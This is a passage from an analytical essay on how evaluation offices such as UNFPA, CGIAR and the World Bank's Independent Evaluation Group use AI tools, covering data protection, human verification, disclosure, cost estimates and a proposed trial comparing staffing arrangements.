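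The group's rules also allow staff to decide against using AI for highly sensitive work, such as analysing interviews with vulnerable people. CGIAR tells evaluators never to give vulnerable people's data to a third party's AI service. This rule still allows a team to run a model on its own computers. When UNFPA evaluated its humanitarian work in 15 countries, the team removed personal identifiers from its transcripts before putting the transcripts into Google's NotebookLM. UNFPA (2026) says its contract prevents Google from keeping the data or using it for anything else.

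CGIAR's definition of vulnerable people includes refugees and anyone else who could be harmed if their data were published, so it probably covers some of the people UNFPA interviewed. Reasonable offices have therefore adopted different rules for similar material. An ethicist can help a team choose among these rules, but the choice also depends on whether anyone could recognise a speaker from the details that remain.

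The UNFPA evaluation is the clearest example of people taking part at every stage. Its team held more than 600 interviews and group discussions and reviewed more than 1,500 documents. NotebookLM summarised transcripts and suggested themes, while evaluators coded by hand against an agreed framework. NotebookLM also extracted passages from the documents and flagged where sources agreed or conflicted. Evaluators checked its output against the sources and corrected or discarded errors. Evaluation managers discussed the analysis at one workshop, and the evaluation's reference group reviewed the AI-supported findings at another.

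Coding by hand alongside the tool can reveal what the tool left out, but it also limits the time saved. UNFPA reports a "verified cost saving" of $12,000 but doesn't explain the calculation or say whether it subtracts the hours spent checking. It also found that the tool's analysis "can be superficial" and that complex interpretation still depends on evaluators. It values the tool's ability to handle French and Spanish, since seven of the 15 countries are French- or Spanish-speaking and a rushed team might have neglected their documents.

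The office had prepared for this over several years. While drafting its AI strategy, UNFPA (2024) consulted its legal unit, ethics office, IT department, and regional and country evaluation staff. Segone later advised other evaluation offices to write ethical AI use into contracts, have contractors state which models they will use, and allow time for people to verify each round of analysis.

A smaller organisation may not be able to carry out so many checks. Suppose a charity evaluates its work in 20 countries with 60 remote interviews and no field visits. An intern runs the AI tools, an LLM drafts a case study for each country, and the charity's contacts there check the drafts.

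Using country contacts would be sensible because they could notice errors and omissions that nobody at headquarters would. But each case study would draw on only about three interviews, and a contact who works on the programme may not want to correct an account that is too favourable. The intern may know the most about how the AI reached its results but be the least able to tell a director that the results are wrong, so a written right to stop the work would be especially useful to the intern.

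CGIAR puts more emphasis on agreement in advance. In its guidance, it asks commissioners, managers and evaluators to negotiate specific uses of AI as well as general principles. It also asks them to include the evaluation's other stakeholders, whose comfort with AI affects whether they accept the findings. If someone objects during the work, the team should be prepared to change its plan.

CGIAR also provides a sample clause for consultants' contracts. The consultant promises to use AI responsibly, protect data and report concerns promptly. She must disclose any use involving personal or sensitive data and get approval first. The clause imposes no duty on CGIAR in return, such as paying for checks or replying to requests within a week. It also requires no prior approval for having an LLM draft conclusions from public documents, although this could affect the report more than transcribing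 one sensitive interview. A commissioner that copies the clause should add duties of its own and require prior approval for LLM-drafted conclusions.

### Principles that someone can check

The UN Evaluation Group (UNEG) approved its five ethical principles for AI in 2025. In ALNAP's edition of his commentary, Sagmeister summarises them under the four headings in the table. An auditor can check part of what each heading covers.

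| Principle | What an auditor can check | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability | Whether the report names the tools, their tasks and a responsible person | Whether the team has left out any use |
| Fairness and inclusivity | Error rates for each group, and who took part in interpreting the findings | Whether those people had any influence |
| Data protection | Contracts, access records and proof of deletion | Whether the remaining details identify someone |
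| Validity and reliability | Agreement with careful human codes, and results of repeated runs | Whether the themes suit the question |

Validity and reliability are the easiest principles to quantify, so a team may treat them as the whole of ethics. A draft that Segone presented in 2024 had eight principles, including "do no harm" and "upholding human rights". An auditor can't confirm from the files that either was followed, because the harm may occur months after publication, for example when an official works out who complained about the seed list. Someone has to keep in touch with the villages to learn of it.

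Disclosing how AI was used makes most of the other checks possible. CGIAR says that evaluators tend to neglect this, and that editing a paragraph with AI differs greatly from having AI write most of a chapter. Good disclosure therefore lists tasks as well as tools. UNFPA's evaluation report has an annex that describes the use of AI at each stage, whereas the office's web article about the evaluation says only that people wrote it "with AI support". That is enough for a news item, but a donor reading an evaluation report would need more detail to know which findings to question.

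Nafizah and colleagues advise UK Research and Innovation to stress to its evaluators that disclosing AI use increases trust. Disclosure can also reduce trust. Reviewers in the British government's comparison admitted they were more suspicious of text they knew was AI-assisted. GPPi's edition of Sagmeister's commentary notes that consultants sometimes use AI for more than they admit. A commissioner that wants honest disclosure should tell bidders which uses it accepts and apply the same rules to everyone, so that a team doesn't lose the contract because it disclosed its AI use and a competitor didn't.

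### Two ways to allocate people's time

UNFPA had people review AI's work at every stage. In May 2026, Sagmeister proposed instead that people focus on the work where he thinks AI is weakest. AI would do most of the desk review and data collection, while people would spend more time on analysis. They would also stay involved after the final report, with milestones at three and six months, to help carry out its recommendations and press the organisation when it stalls.

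Sagmeister distinguishes evaluations that an organisation intends to learn from and those that it commissions mainly to comply with rules. His estimates for a large UN evaluation are:

| | Typical now | AI-supported, for learning | AI-supported, for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' days | 100–120 | 50–65 | 20–30 |
| Days for follow-up | Almost none | 15–20 | None proposed |
| Total cost | €100,000–150,000 | €50,000–80,000 | €30,000–45,000 |

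The second commentary gives the present cost as "100,000 to 50,000 euros", which must be a slip. Both the ALNAP and GPPi editions of the first give the range in the table. At that range, the compliance version costs about 30% of the present price, which fits his "roughly a third". The learning version costs about half the present price, comparing the midpoints of the ranges.

These are one experienced evaluator's estimates, not results from completed evaluations. The new totals cover outside consultants and about €5,000 for AI tools. Sagmeister wants evaluation offices to do the desk review themselves, at what he calls little extra cost, but their staff would have to assemble the files, run the tool and check the results. Part of the saving would therefore come from moving work from consultants to salaried staff. Once follow-up is subtracted, the learning version leaves only 35 to 45 consultant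 days for everything from design to the final report.

UNFPA's experience suggests a smaller saving, at least from using AI in analysis. It saved $12,000, or roughly €10,000, which is at most a tenth of a typical evaluation's cost, and its evaluation was much larger than typical. Sagmeister could still be right, because he expects to save mainly on data collection, and UNFPA kept its human interviewers. But as far as the organisations compared here report, no one has yet published accounts for an evaluation that followed his plan from start to finish.

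Sagmeister's plan would work best when most interviewees are officials who can speak by video and whose views also appear in documents. It would change less in the maize evaluation, since he keeps human interviewers for affected populations. That exception matters because a team can repeat a poor analysis but usually can't recover what an interviewer failed to notice. His case for follow-up is strong whatever AI can do, because an evaluator who returns after six months may learn that the ministry has changed the trainer but not the seed list.

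His plan also poses two risks to independence. First, if the unit that ran a programme prepares the desk review, outside evaluators will start from its account, and reports commissioned by such units already tend to be more positive. Sagmeister would have the evaluators look for what the review missed, which helps if they can search the original files. Second, an evaluator who has helped carry out a reform during follow-up is no longer a neutral judge of it, so someone else should do the next evaluation.

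People can take part at every stage without doing every task. In the maize evaluation, they coded all the hill interviews but only a sample from the plain. The team used a test to decide on this split after the contract had set aside the working days. A split fixed before the test would have put too many people on the plain or too few on the hills.

### Obstacles

Most evaluation teams don't have a data scientist, let alone an ethicist. The Independent Evaluation Group can draw on the World Bank's IT department, which has helped adapt tools to its needs, and on its own training academy. The group reports that the academy's clinics, which covered data privacy among other subjects, had 100 participations in the financial year 2025. A charity with two evaluators can't copy this, but it could share a data scientist with other charities or reuse a tested set-up. The OECD says its network of aid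 evaluators is collecting cases with instructions for repeating them. A charity would still have to test a borrowed prompt on its own languages and programmes.

Professions also use the same words differently. "Validation" can mean testing an AI system on new data, but at the Independent Evaluation Group it also means reviewing Bank staff's reports on their own projects. "Bias" is more confusing. UNFPA's strategy lists it both as a methodological problem, where it is a source of error, and as an ethical one, alongside discrimination. A data scientist may call an LLM biased because it understates satisfaction equally in both districts, while an ethicist may mean that it treats one district worse than the other. A team can avoid the confusion by writing down the error it wants to prevent, such as "satisfaction in the hills appears higher than it was".

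Ethicists often have the least influence when they join last. If the team asks for advice after the interviews, the farmers have already signed the consent form and can't opt out before someone uploads their words, so the ethicist can only approve or forbid the plan. If she joins before the contract is signed, she can suggest a different question, safer storage for the recordings or a way to do without names. CGIAR therefore asks evaluators to assess AI tools before using them and to seek ethics review where relevant, especially for work with people or sensitive data. Early advice may take only a day or two.

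Money may be the most serious obstacle. Sagmeister warns that organisations could keep the savings, trim their evaluation budgets and end up with cheaper, more automated evaluations that fewer people use. A finance department can see at once that coding took 11 fewer days, but it can't see that a hill farmer's account was misread. To protect the saved time, the commissioner can fix the total budget before the team tests any AI and state in the contract how the team will use those days, for example for a second visit to the hills. Segone's office designed a scorecard that records quality, ethics and users' experience as well as time and cost, which makes it harder to judge a tool by its savings alone.

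### Testing one arrangement against another

UNFPA, CGIAR and the Independent Evaluation Group each describe their own way of working, but none compares it with another. Their accounts show that these arrangements are feasible, but not that they produce fewer errors or more useful findings. The British government's trial compared one researcher using AI with one working without it, and the experiments on human–AI teams mostly used short tasks with known answers, so neither is enough to determine how an evaluation office should divide work among its staff.

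A large office could compare two ways of allocating people's time. UNFPA planned 64 country programme evaluations for 2024 to 2027. An office with a similar programme could randomly assign 32 evaluations to have people review the AI's work at every stage, and the other 32 to concentrate people on analysis and follow-up, with the same budget for each group. Auditors who didn't know which group a report came from could then check 50 of its claims against the recordings and documents, and calculate the share that the evidence didn't support.

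With 32 reports in each group, the office would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is about 4 percentage points if the share of unsupported claims varied between reports with a standard deviation of 6 points. It could easily miss a smaller difference. The auditors should also ask some of the people interviewed whether they recognise the report's account of their village, because a claim can match a transcript that doesn't mention that an official was in the room. A year later, the office could count how many recommendations managers had carried out from each group of evaluations. Sagmeister's plan ought to do better on this measure if he is right about follow-up.
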